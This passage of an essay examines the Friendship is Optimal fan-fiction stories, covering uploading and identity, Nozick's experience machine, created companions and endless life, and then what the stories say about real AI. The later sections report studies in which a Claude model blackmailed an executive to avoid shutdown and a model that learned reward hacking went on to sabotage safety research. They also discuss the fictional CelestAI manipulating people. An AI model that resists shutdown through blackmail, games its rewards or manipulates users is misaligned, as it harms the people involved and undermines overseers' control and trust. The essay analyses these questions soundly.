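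They were more evenly divided about the teletransporter, with 35.2% for survival and 40.1% for death. The difference probably reflects doubts about whether a computer could be conscious, since Parfit's traveller gets a new biological brain. Only 39.2% thought that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 26.8% rejected this. The question about uploading therefore combines both of Chalmers's worries, and somebody could answer "death" because they think the emulation would be a different person or because they think it wouldn't be conscious.

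The answers also tend to follow from wider theories. Chalmers gives figures from a 2009 survey that asked about the teletransporter but not about uploading. Among philosophers who favoured the psychological view of identity, 67% said that the traveller survives and 22% that he dies. Among those who favoured the biological view, the figures were 12% and 70%. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) found a similar pattern in the later survey, where people who thought they would survive teletransportation tended to think they would survive uploading. It also notes weaker links to the beliefs that future AI could be conscious and that the Chinese Room understands Chinese.

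Although a poll like this is weak evidence about who is right, it is good evidence that informed people disagree, so neither Síofra's fear nor her eventual decision is foolish. The organisers didn't claim that it was a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophers' views converge on the truth over time. The uploading question didn't cover an emulation that had also become a pony. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and most of those who answered the uploading question had volunteered for extra questions.

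The 54.2% is a share of philosophers, not Síofra's chance of dying, and the philosophers could all be wrong. Still, such division among specialists is a reason not to be very confident either way. This uncertainty matters more to a healthy woman of forty-six, who may have decades to lose, than to the terminally ill people who were among the first to upload.

### Whether anyone could find out

Chalmers expects that if uploading becomes common, most people will come to accept it, because they will meet uploaded friends and relatives who behave normally and say they are still there. He thinks the belief that these people have died will come to seem faintly ridiculous.

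He is probably right about what people would believe, but a pessimist also expects the uploads to say that they have survived. A faithful copy of Síofra would remember sitting down in the chair and be relieved to have woken up. If a copy is exactly as likely as a survivor to report this, no number of such reports should change the odds of survival. The reports are even less useful because CelestAI controls what people see of Equestria. Greg couldn't tell whether his parents had really held the conversation it showed him.

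Experiments could help with some of the surrounding questions. Scientists might discover that no computer can reproduce what neurons do. Síofra could hide a key in Berlin and tell nobody, and her friends could later ask Lavender where it was. If Lavender had no idea, even a philosopher who held the psychological view would start to doubt that Síofra had survived. But if Lavender described the hiding place perfectly, that would only show that the machine had recorded Síofra's memories well, which the biological theorist doesn't deny.

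Lavender can't find out for herself either, because she would have had the same experience of waking up in Equestria if she were a new person. If the pessimists are right, Síofra no longer exists and can't find out. Someone who believes in heaven, by contrast, can expect to learn that she was right if she wakes up there.

On Parfit's view, once Síofra knows that her brain will become powder and that her memories and character will continue in Canterlot, she may know everything that is going to happen. Whether to call the pony "me" would then be a choice of words, like deciding whether a rebuilt ship is the same ship. Chalmers is less sure, because whether he will survive seems to him a deeper question than that.

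Even if Parfit is right, Síofra still has to decide how much to fear the scan. CelestAI could presumably remove that fear as easily as it removed her clumsiness, but Hanna's rule forbids it to alter anyone's mind without consent. It therefore has to talk people out of the fear while they are human. It can remove the fear directly only once they have agreed to upload, and by then the person who was afraid is dead, if the pessimists are right.

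## What a life made to fit one person is worth

If the optimists are right, Síofra is the mare who wakes up in the castle bed. She has moved into a world that CelestAI built around her tastes, among company she is almost sure to like, and she may live there for millions of years. Someone could be certain that the scan preserves the person and still not want that life.

### What ponies do all day

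CelestAI keeps the parts of having a body that people enjoy. According to TV Tropes, ponies eat and have sex but never need a toilet, and anyone who prefers can give up food and sex too. Each pony owns a chest that holds far more than its size suggests, and Light Sparks thinks enough magic could turn one into a room. CelestAI has also saved a copy of all human art, so a pony in a fairy-tale kingdom can presumably still watch old films.

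Characters have jobs, but nothing would go wrong if nobody did them. Limeade works as a maid in the castle at Canterlot, where CelestAI could keep every room clean without her. She may enjoy the work, but the castle may have maids only because Síofra always imagined castles that way.

High status is easier to get in a shard than on Earth, where Lars could have it only if other people had less. CelestAI can create ponies who are content to have less. Lavender has a bedroom in a castle and a princess who tucks her in, and nobody seems to envy her. The game's badges carry over too, and the pop-up notices in Ponyfeather Publishing's anthology interrupt the reader much as they would a pony.

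Some emigrants fight and kill because it satisfies their values, even though the Hasbro executive who proposed the game liked the idea of one that wasn't mainly about violence. Their victims presumably go to the hospital and recover. CelestAI could also play the victims itself, as it played Butterscotch before she had a mind of her own, and the attackers would not know the difference.

Emigrants may see little of one another. Chatoyance, in *Caelum Est Conterrens*, mentions whole cities in which everyone used to be human, but says they are rare. She gives two conflicting totals for the population, so the average shard has either about thirty-three or about thirty-three thousand inhabitants, most of them created by CelestAI in either case. This follows from CelestAI's goal. Two emigrants who share a street may want different things from it, but CelestAI can create a neighbour who wants whatever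 suits the emigrant next door. Distance can also be welcome. When CelestAI showed Greg his parents flirting in Equestria, he said he would sooner have more people vomit on him and stab him than watch that for eternity.

Emigrants can still be embarrassed or suffer mentally in a shard. Lars suffered for a month, and Silver Star for much longer. Lavender's troubles on her first day are comic. She lies across Thunder Steed for so long that he says he needs to stay behind and stretch his back, and she feels guilty for hurting him. Limeade has to explain that he didn't mind at all. CelestAI could have spared Lavender the embarrassment, but Lavender probably values a friend's teasing.

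### Greg's first breakfast

In *Always Say No*, Greg wakes up on a tropical beach. He has kept up a tough front for most of the story, but according to TV Tropes he bursts into tears over his first decent breakfast in years.

Greg's tears are better evidence about the life he left than about the one he has entered. He had been scavenging in empty cities while people shot at him. Before society collapsed, he could have had the same breakfast in any diner, and the diners closed because of CelestAI. Equestria gives Greg back something ordinary, as it gives Lavender back her sense of smell, but CelestAI caused Greg's loss and had nothing to do with Síofra's bicycle accident.

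Greg also knows more than Lavender about how he got there, because CelestAI admits how far it manipulated him. It tells him that he fears it at some level, although he had claimed not to. He had asked for bluntness while still on Earth, so its honesty suits him as well as its soothing answers suit Lavender. CelestAI is less open with everyone else, and during one private talk with Greg it makes noises that would convince any eavesdropper that they were having sex.

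The dead characters CelestAI rebuilds as ponies are bound to suit the people grieving for them. If CelestAI rebuilt Keith's daughter from her family's memories, for example, the filly would have all the qualities they had noticed but none of the secrets his daughter had kept from them.

That might be enough to comfort a relative who understood what the filly was. If the relative thought she was the girl from the fire, the comfort would depend on a mistake. The truth matters to the filly too, because she would grow up believing that she had died in a fire, and somebody would have to decide whether to tell her that it had happened to another child.

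### Whether anything done there matters

On Earth, Greg said that nothing he could do in Equestria would matter. If he meant that he could affect nobody, he was wrong. Thunder Steed is happier because Lavender kissed him, and if Thunder Steed has a mind, his happiness is as real as anyone's. Most people on Earth also affect only a few others, and they don't usually conclude that their lives are pointless.

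But CelestAI makes up for whatever an emigrant does wrong. If Lavender were cruel to Thunder Steed, CelestAI would console him or find him somebody kinder, so nobody there can be indispensable the way Greg was to Lydia.

Discoveries have a similar limit. Light Sparks works hard at magic and is proud of his breakthroughs, but CelestAI designed the magic and knew every answer in advance. His work is like solving a very good crossword. The effort is still real, because he didn't know the answers and worked them out himself. Someone who studies mainly for the pleasure of understanding loses very little by this, but anyone who wants to add to what everybody knows can't do so in a subject where CelestAI already knows everything.

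Whether Greg's complaint is a good reason to refuse therefore depends on what a person was doing on Earth. It is a strong reason for him, and would be for a surgeon, but Síofra gives no sign that she thinks anyone in Berlin needed her.

The complaint is much weaker once the last man is dead, because no human is left outside to help. But other intelligent species remain outside, and CelestAI goes on to break down those that don't count as human under its program. An emigrant who learned of this might think stopping it mattered more than anything in her shard. TV Tropes supposes that nobody inside will ever find out or be able to stop it.

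### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Its users would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, convinced they were writing a great novel or making a friend. They could choose two years of experiences from a catalogue, then come out briefly to choose the next two. If only experiences mattered, everyone would have good reason to use the machine.

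Nozick thought people would refuse to enter the machine, and he gave three reasons. They want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and somebody floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. The machine would also confine them to a world no deeper than human beings can make. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 76.9% of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards staying out, and 13.3% accepted or leaned towards going in.

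Felipe De Brigard suspected that many people refuse because they are attached to the life they already have. For *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine an official coming to the door and telling them that, through a mistake, they had been in such a machine all along. They could leave for their real life, or stay and forget the conversation. Of the students told nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay. Of those told that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, 87% did. Of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, half still did.

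If contact with reality were what people cared about most, nearly everyone in the third group should have left. The groups were small, and students may not answer as other people would. Some may also have stayed because leaving would mean losing everyone they knew, a reason Nozick would respect. But the results suggest that people refuse to enter the machine partly because they are reluctant to change lives at all.

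Dan Weijers reached a similar conclusion in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). When he gave students a version of Nozick's story, 84% refused to connect, but many of their reasons had little to do with reality, such as fear that the machine would break down. He then asked them to choose on behalf of a stranger who had already spent about half the time in a machine, so that neither life was the familiar one. Their answers split almost evenly.

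In *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the machine with pills. Of the people they asked, 29% would connect to the machine, 53% would take a pill that gave them the same sort of pleasant experiences, and 89% would take a pill that helped them function better in their ordinary lives. People apparently dislike tanks and electrodes, and they like improvements that let them keep their ordinary lives.

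CelestAI avoids most of what put these people off. By the time Síofra sits in the chair, she has spent months of evenings in Equestria and has friends there, so she is closer to Weijers's stranger than to someone looking at Nozick's tank for the first time. CelestAI also presents much of its work on her as repair, the kind of help Hindriks and Douven found most popular. But Síofra has to leave Earth to have her nose mended, so CelestAI can't make the move look small.

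De Brigard's results also suggest that the emigrants' loyalty is weak evidence that Equestria is better than Earth. If half of his students would turn down Monaco to stay in a life they had just learned was fake, the emigrants would probably want to stay in Equestria even if it were rather worse than Earth.

A shard also differs from Nozick's machine in ways that matter to his argument. Lavender knows where she is. Nobody wrote her next two years in advance, so what she does affects what happens next. Most importantly, Limeade has a mind and was really waiting by the bed, whereas the machine's user only seems to have a friend. Chalmers's *Reality+* (2022) defends virtual worlds on similar grounds, arguing that people's actions in them can be real and their lives there meaningful.

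That answers the part of Nozick's case about doing things and being somebody. Lavender can be kind, because there is somebody to be kind to. It answers the part about depth less well. CelestAI alone made everything Lavender will ever meet, to please her, including the friends who are the best reason to think she isn't in an experience machine. Although CelestAI is far cleverer than any human being, Lavender will never come across anything that CelestAI didn't want her to find.

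### Companions who were made to love

Chatoyance's narrator says that the created minds are equal to the emigrants in every respect and far outnumber them, and that CelestAI satisfies the created minds' values in return for their help in satisfying others'. If the created minds count equally, most of what is good or bad about Equestria happens to them. A shard that fits one emigrant perfectly would be a terrible place if thirty ponies had to suffer to make it fit.

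They don't seem to be suffering. Limeade has a job, a charming boyfriend and a friend she has longed to see. The boyfriend exists at least as much for her sake as for Lavender's. Thunder Steed's joy at Lavender's arrival is touching if it is real, and Chatoyance gives no reason to think it isn't. It is also what you would expect from a stallion CelestAI made to love her.

Thunder Steed could never have withheld his love from Lavender, but that seems a weak reason for her to value it less. People on Earth don't choose whom they fall in love with either, and they don't think less of a mother's love because she couldn't help it. Lavender would have more reason to worry if he would adore her however she behaved, because then his love would have little to do with what she was like.

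Gingersnap's quarrels with Silver Star show that a created pony can argue back. The quarrels seem to be what he needed, because he had no patience with a mare who merely seemed perfect. If CelestAI expected them to win him over, even her defiance is part of what makes her suit him. She may be entirely sincere, but he would still have no way of meeting a pony whom CelestAI had not chosen with him in mind.

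It is harder to say whether CelestAI wrongs the ponies. According to TV Tropes, emigrants can have any or all of the ponies in their shards, and Hoppy Times' shard is full of mares. If CelestAI had altered human women to want him, it would have done them a great wrong, because they would have had other wishes first, but the mares never had other wishes. Parfit pointed out a difficulty with complaints of this sort in *Reasons and Persons*, which is that if a mare's only alternative was never to have existed, and her life is worth living, it isn't clear that making her the way she is has left her worse off.

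The philosopher Steve Petersen used a similar argument in *Designing People to Serve* (2012) to defend making artificial people who want to do chores. He argued that someone who loves laundry, and gets to do it, is living as they wish. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagreed in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They thought anyone who makes such a person should design them to see their own life as valuable in itself, and leave them free to examine their values and perhaps reject them.

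Limeade comes fairly close to that standard. She enjoys things that have nothing to do with Lavender, and she might stop being a maid if she grew tired of it. A mare whose only wish was to be available to Hoppy Times would not meet the standard, however cheerful she was. He may have a hundred mares like Limeade, but readers can't tell because the novella doesn't show their lives away from him.

CelestAI could avoid the problem by giving the mares no minds and playing them itself. Nobody would then be created to serve anyone, but Hoppy Times would have no company except CelestAI, much like a man in Nozick's tank. CelestAI gave Butterscotch a mind of her own when David emigrated, presumably because he wanted a real companion. CelestAI then had to satisfy her as well as David, and David could hurt her.

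### Whether contented ponies can judge

In 1861, John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who know both. Emigrants are the only people who have lived as both humans and ponies, so on Mill's test they should be the best judges of Equestria. But CelestAI has altered every one of them, so Lavender's opinion of Equestria may be a result of those changes.

The adjustment isn't always a reason to ignore her. CelestAI restored her sense of smell, which makes her a better judge of dinner than Síofra was. People who recover from depression also see their lives differently, and we don't tell them to trust only what they thought when they were ill. A change can improve people's judgement by letting them notice more, but it makes their judgement less useful when it only stops them from minding.

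Lars's change was of the second kind, since it made him enjoy being a pony while Equestria stayed the same. He wasn't mistaken before or after it, because his enjoyment depended on his own mind as well as on Equestria. If enjoyment is what makes a life good, CelestAI made his life better. If something else matters too, such as having a use for one's talents, his enjoyment doesn't show that he has it. Knowing that Lars enjoyed his new life also wouldn't help someone like Silver Star, who was deciding whether to accept an alteration of his own.

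Lavender is a more convincing witness because CelestAI has left so much of her unease alone. When CelestAI tells her she was brave, she doesn't believe it, and thinks she will need time and more evidence. When it offers to sing her a lullaby, she nods, though part of her is embarrassed and rebels. If CelestAI had wanted only a grateful pony, it would have been simpler to remove the embarrassment along with the clumsiness. She can evidently still dislike things, so she is more credible when she likes most of what she finds.

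She can't tell which of her reactions CelestAI changed before she woke up, though, and she would have no reason to look for a doubt that had disappeared. An outsider could partly judge her new life by what she wanted while she was still Síofra. She wanted friends, her health and an end to her job, and she has them all. Her unaltered self would have recognised these as good things, so their value doesn't depend on how she feels now. But her calm about having her mind read may have come from her change into a pony.

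### Living there for ever

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that nobody should want to live forever. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman who drinks an elixir and stays forty-two for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a person of her character has already happened, and she has become bored and cold. She refuses to drink the elixir again, and dies. Williams thought an endless life could appeal to someone only if the person living it would still be them, and if it offered something that they, as they are now, have reason to want.

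Síofra, in *Caelum Est Conterrens*, uploads at forty-six, which makes her a good test of this. Readers remember the story for its contrast between minds that grow without limit and minds that forget and repeat. Both have trouble meeting Williams's conditions, the first because they change so much and the second because they change so little.

A mind that never grows has a fixed number of parts, and each part can be in only so many states. With *n* on-off switches there are 2*ⁿ* arrangements, so a mind that lives for more moments than that must repeat one. Five hundred million years contain about sixteen quadrillion seconds, and fifty-four switches are enough to have a different arrangement for each. A pony's mind has vastly more parts than that, so it doesn't have to repeat a state exactly even on the novella's timescale. But its memory fills up much sooner. A pony who wants to stay the same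 size must eventually lose old memories to make room for new ones, and can then enjoy the same things again without knowing it.

Growing avoids this but sacrifices familiarity. It has already separated Crystal Seed, who was once Amy, from Mistral. If she keeps growing for a million years, her mind will change only a little each day, but she may end up caring about nothing that Amy cared about. Even if every change satisfied her, Amy would have little reason to look forward to the result.

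Someone who grows also needs more hardware. CelestAI threw away the common part of Síofra's mind to save memory. Many minds growing for ever would need ever more matter, which CelestAI gets by taking apart planets. If the matter within its reach is finite, even these ponies will one day have to stop growing and begin to forget.

Forgetting lets a person stay roughly who they are. If Lavender lost her memories of Equestria every few centuries, she could discover cider again, and Thunder Steed could give her another first kiss. But her experiences would not build on one another, and she could never look back on a thousand years of marriage. Thunder Steed would have to forget too, or else remember all the earlier first kisses and keep quiet about them. The emigrants who ask to be born again as foals already choose something like this, though not because they are bored.

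Whether the repeats are worth anything depends on what makes a life good. If each kiss is good because of how it feels at the time, the thousandth is as good as the first, and CelestAI can keep adding more. But if a life is good partly because of where it leads, living the same two centuries again adds very little. John Martin Fischer, replying to Williams in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), observed that some pleasures wear out after a few repetitions, while others, such as good meals and music, stay appealing if they are spaced far enough apart. On that view, Lavender might not need to forget at all if she left enough time between pleasures such as cider.

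CelestAI can also remove boredom from anyone who asks. Lavender could then remember ten thousand lullabies and still enjoy the next one. She wouldn't have to forget or grow, but her contentment would be like Lars's. It would show that she no longer minded the repetition, but not that the next lullaby had anything new to offer.

Čapek's heroine could die by refusing the elixir, but a pony who wants to die must first convince CelestAI, who can offer to cure the pony's weariness instead.

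## Whether the stories say anything about real AI

A reader can care what happens to Lavender without expecting anybody to build CelestAI. Skyros, for example, considered returning to the setting's early years because they would make a better story. Other readers take the setting as a warning, or even as a rough forecast. Iceman, who wrote the novella partly to make people worry about AI, encouraged that reading.

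Nobody seems to have counted how many readers found Equestria appealing. Gwern recalls that they split about evenly between seeing it as a utopia and as a dystopia, but this is an impression, and it isn't clear whose reactions he had in mind. According to *MLP*, he had seen only the two pilot episodes of the series when he came across the novella, and he did not watch the rest until about five years later, so the readers he knew may have cared more about AI than about ponies. He names *Caelum Est Conterrens* as the story that followed, but describes the split only for the novella. The praise under *Caelum*'s early chapters is also weak evidence, since it comes from people who had chosen to read the story.

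Readers also differ in what they compare Equestria with. Someone who calls it hell but prefers it to the present world compares it with ordinary life. The Eldraeverse post compares it with what other badly designed AIs would do. Its writer calls the novella a perfect example of getting a godlike AI wrong by the tiniest amount, but still thinks the humans were lucky. A LessWrong commenter said they could "live with CelestAI" and doubted that the most likely real outcome would be as good. These readers might agree about every detail of Lavender's day and still judge it differently.

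*Varieties of Doom*, a long essay about the ways AI could turn out badly, describes the novella as nominally a horror story whose main effect is to make readers want pony heaven. The essay offers no survey to support this, but if it is right, many readers were attracted to the future the novella was meant to warn them about.

### Iceman's second thoughts

In November 2023, eleven years after the novella came out, Iceman published a post withdrawing it as a prediction, writing that it "did not predict how things have turned out". In the setting, programmers write an AI by hand and give it a stated goal, which it then maximises. Companies were instead making AI by training neural networks, which Iceman considered a different kind of thing.

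Economists would call CelestAI an expected-utility maximiser. Its utility function gives every possible outcome a score. To choose between two actions, CelestAI takes each one, multiplies the score of each outcome by the chance that the action will lead to it, and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the higher total. The scores depend on how well it satisfies people's values through friendship and ponies. They also depend on how Hanna's program defines words such as "human" and "consent", and much of the plot comes from those definitions.

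Programmers don't write definitions like these into a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Developers train a network to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, adjusting it slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. They then train it further by rewarding the behaviour they want. According to *Varieties of Doom*, Iceman argued in the post that such a model learns human values from the text it is trained on, and lacks the kind of utility function that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had expected an advanced AI to have.

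Iceman took at least one scene, in which an AI's plague would freeze every face into a smile, directly from Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* (2008). In the essay, Yudkowsky argues with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed that an AI could learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then work to increase it. Yudkowsky feared that such an AI might fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a powerful AI would read expressions better than people do and would not be fooled. Because they were arguing about an AI that learns its goal from examples, the idea behind the plague is closer to modern training than CelestAI is, though it takes up very little of the novella.

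The post also recommended a critic of Yudkowsky, Quintin Pope. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope expects future advances to resemble past ones and to leave existing methods of controlling AI mostly working. He thinks new training techniques will cause problems, but ordinary engineering ones, and that progress is fast but smooth. Hanna, by contrast, goes from Loki to CelestAI with no series of gradually improving models to practise on.

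Iceman's point about learning values from text is weaker than it looks, because CelestAI knows human values too. It understands what Lars means when he accuses it of coercion, but its program defines the word differently. A language model that has read thousands of discussions of consent can explain why a drunk man's agreement shouldn't count, but that doesn't mean it would act on the explanation.

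Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this objection in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They liken language models to "alien actresses", because an actress can play a kind woman convincingly without being kind. They also doubt that evolution would produce human values again if it restarted from jellyfish, and they see even less reason to expect them from a process as different as training a network. The comparison to actresses assumes that a model has wishes separate from the roles it plays. If a network consists mostly of the roles it has learned, it may have no separate wishes to worry about.

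*Varieties of Doom* gives another reason for thinking Iceman's retraction was premature. It argues that a very capable AI would combine a learned network with a search through possible plans, as a strong chess program does. The network may understand kindness, but the search picks the plan that scores best against the goal, and the longer it runs, the more likely it is to find a plan that exploits some flaw in how the goal was represented. Lars's miserable month is an example of such a plan. Even so, the essay expresses doubt that the first human-level AIs will fill the universe with junk, partly because different networks trained on the same world tend to learn similar concepts. Its position is therefore closer to Iceman's than the word "premature" suggests.

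The LessWrong post *Why We Should Expect Ruthless Sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) concerns AIs much further in the future. It asks readers to imagine sealing AIs in a box and opening it to find as much new science as a civilisation would produce over centuries. By then, most of the AIs' habits would come from whatever had worked inside the box, and very little from the human writing they started from. This argument could be right about the distant successors of 2023's models even if Iceman is right about those models.

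### What training gave the models

Later experiments support about half of Iceman's claim. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices fitted a utility function better. In open-ended decisions, the models consistently picked the outcome they rated highest. Nobody had written these preferences into the models, and no developer would want some of them. Models would give up two lives in Norway to save one in Tanzania, and they valued the wellbeing of AIs above that of some humans. Iceman was right that goals would not be written as a line of code, but trained models do have something like utility functions. The researchers also shifted the preferences towards those of a citizen assembly, which Hanna never had the chance to try.

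Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two studies in 2025 that bear on whether training instils the goals developers intend. In *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers gave models from several companies harmless business goals and access to a fictional firm's email. When Claude Opus 4 discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, it used blackmail in 96% of trials, though the researchers had deliberately left it few other options. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began sabotaging safety research, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating but largely stopped misbehaving in other ways. CelestAI is very different, since finding a loophole would not change its character.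 *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) links deception, threats and blackmail by language models to patterns of human interaction that the models have learned. If so, learning from human text is less reassuring than Iceman made it sound, because that text includes accounts of blackmail.

### Ponies or paperclips

The novella may have been roughly right about what AI would be for, even if it was wrong about how AI works. One LessWrong commenter argued that an AI like CelestAI is much more likely than one that makes paperclips, the usual example of a powerful AI with a worthless goal. The commenter reasoned that more people would try to build CelestAI, and that a trained AI would be more likely to pick up a goal involving ponies because the internet contains more discussion of *My Little Pony* than of paperclips.

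The commenter was at least half joking, but wrote as if language models would train on the comment and told them where to find every episode. Another commenter replied with a spoof encyclopaedia entry purporting to prove that humans have no place in Equestria.

The point about what people want to build is still fair, since a company can sell an AI that satisfies its customers and nobody is asking for a planet of paperclips. But Yudkowsky's example didn't depend on anyone wanting paperclips. In the popular version, as *Varieties of Doom* explains, a factory owner asks for paperclips and gets far too many. Yudkowsky says he had in mind an AI whose training leaves it with some accidental goal, which tiny molecules shaped roughly like paperclips happen to satisfy best. Developers trying to build CelestAI might end up with such an AI.

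The amount of writing about ponies matters even less. Reading a lot about *My Little Pony* will make a model good at discussing ponies, but it need not give the model goals involving them, just as reading a lot about murder need not make it murderous. The commenter's argument does show that the designers' intentions make some failures more likely than others. An AI that companies train to please people seems more likely to go wrong by flattering them, or by becoming hard to leave, than by pursuing an unrelated goal such as metalwork. Síofra's evenings with her PonyPad are closer to that kind of failure than the dismantling of the Milky Way is.

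*Varieties of Doom* also questions whether one small team could get as far ahead of everyone else as Hanna's studio does. The essayist recalls that many people on LessWrong once hoped to do something similar with "a brain in a box in a basement", but argues that progress has depended mostly on computing power, which such a team would lack. AI that does AI research could still give one developer a commanding lead, but it would probably be a developer with its own data centres.

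### Whether fan fiction spread the fear

Another LessWrong commenter argued, more harshly, that fear of AI gets much of its force from fan fiction, an idea the commenter credited to two other people in a Discord chat. On this view, writing about AI catastrophe is constructed like good fan fiction, and a large share of the people who worry about it came to the subject through *Friendship is Optimal* or *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long retelling of Harry Potter. The commenter thought these readers then gave the stories' assumptions more credence than the evidence justified, and even said that the whole case for catastrophe rests on essentially fictional stories.

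One person replied that this seemed "pretty clearly false". The commenter conceded that the researchers in that person's circle did not rely on fan fiction, but still suspected that many non-experts on the forum did so without noticing. Another reader, who was worried about AI, had deliberately avoided the Harry Potter story for this reason and read little fiction of any kind. The commenter answered that they hadn't meant to affect anyone so drastically.

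Nobody in the exchange offered figures for how many people had come to the subject through either story. Even good figures would show only how people had first heard of the idea, and someone can first hear of a real danger in a novel. The timing also weakens the charge in this case, because Yudkowsky published the argument about smiling faces in 2008, four years before Iceman put it into a story. The novella could have made the argument vivid to people who had never read the original or looked for objections to it. Those readers may know the smiling plague but not Hibbard's reply.

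Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. Mechanize is an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so it has an interest in answering them. The essay objects that nearly every chapter of their book opens with an allegory or is itself fiction, where a reader would expect evidence. An author can use a parable to explain how something might happen, but the author also chooses the outcome. Iceman decided that CelestAI would win, and the later writers mostly had to keep that outcome.

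### The novella's influence and the other stories'

Some people who write about AI have drawn on the novella. *Varieties of Doom* uses it to explain a fear that machines will one day meet every human desire, including the desire for company, better than other humans can. The essayist suggests that CelestAI makes pony friends for people because they would resent spending all day with something so much better than themselves. The essay also treats Iceman, Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander as the three writers behind a common hope that humanity will live on an AI's generosity and invent ever more elaborate games. On another forum, a commenter who seems to be an academic described getting puzzled looks when bringing up the novella at AI conferences, so it is evidently not a standard reference there.

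There is far less evidence that the other Optimalverse stories have influenced thinking about AI safety. The dispute over fan fiction was about Iceman's novella and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, and no one involved mentioned Chatoyance, Defoloce or Eakin. Gwern mentions *Caelum* in passing. Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, recommended *The Law Offices of Artemis, Stella & Beat* for its characters but drew no lesson about AI from it.

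Some of the stories explore questions that safety researchers care about, such as how an AI could follow a rule about consent and still get its way. Researchers could find the stories useful, but there is no sign that any have used them. Even TV Tropes contributors, who know these stories better than most people, attribute the growing concern about AI among governments and prominent people to the rapid progress of machine learning.
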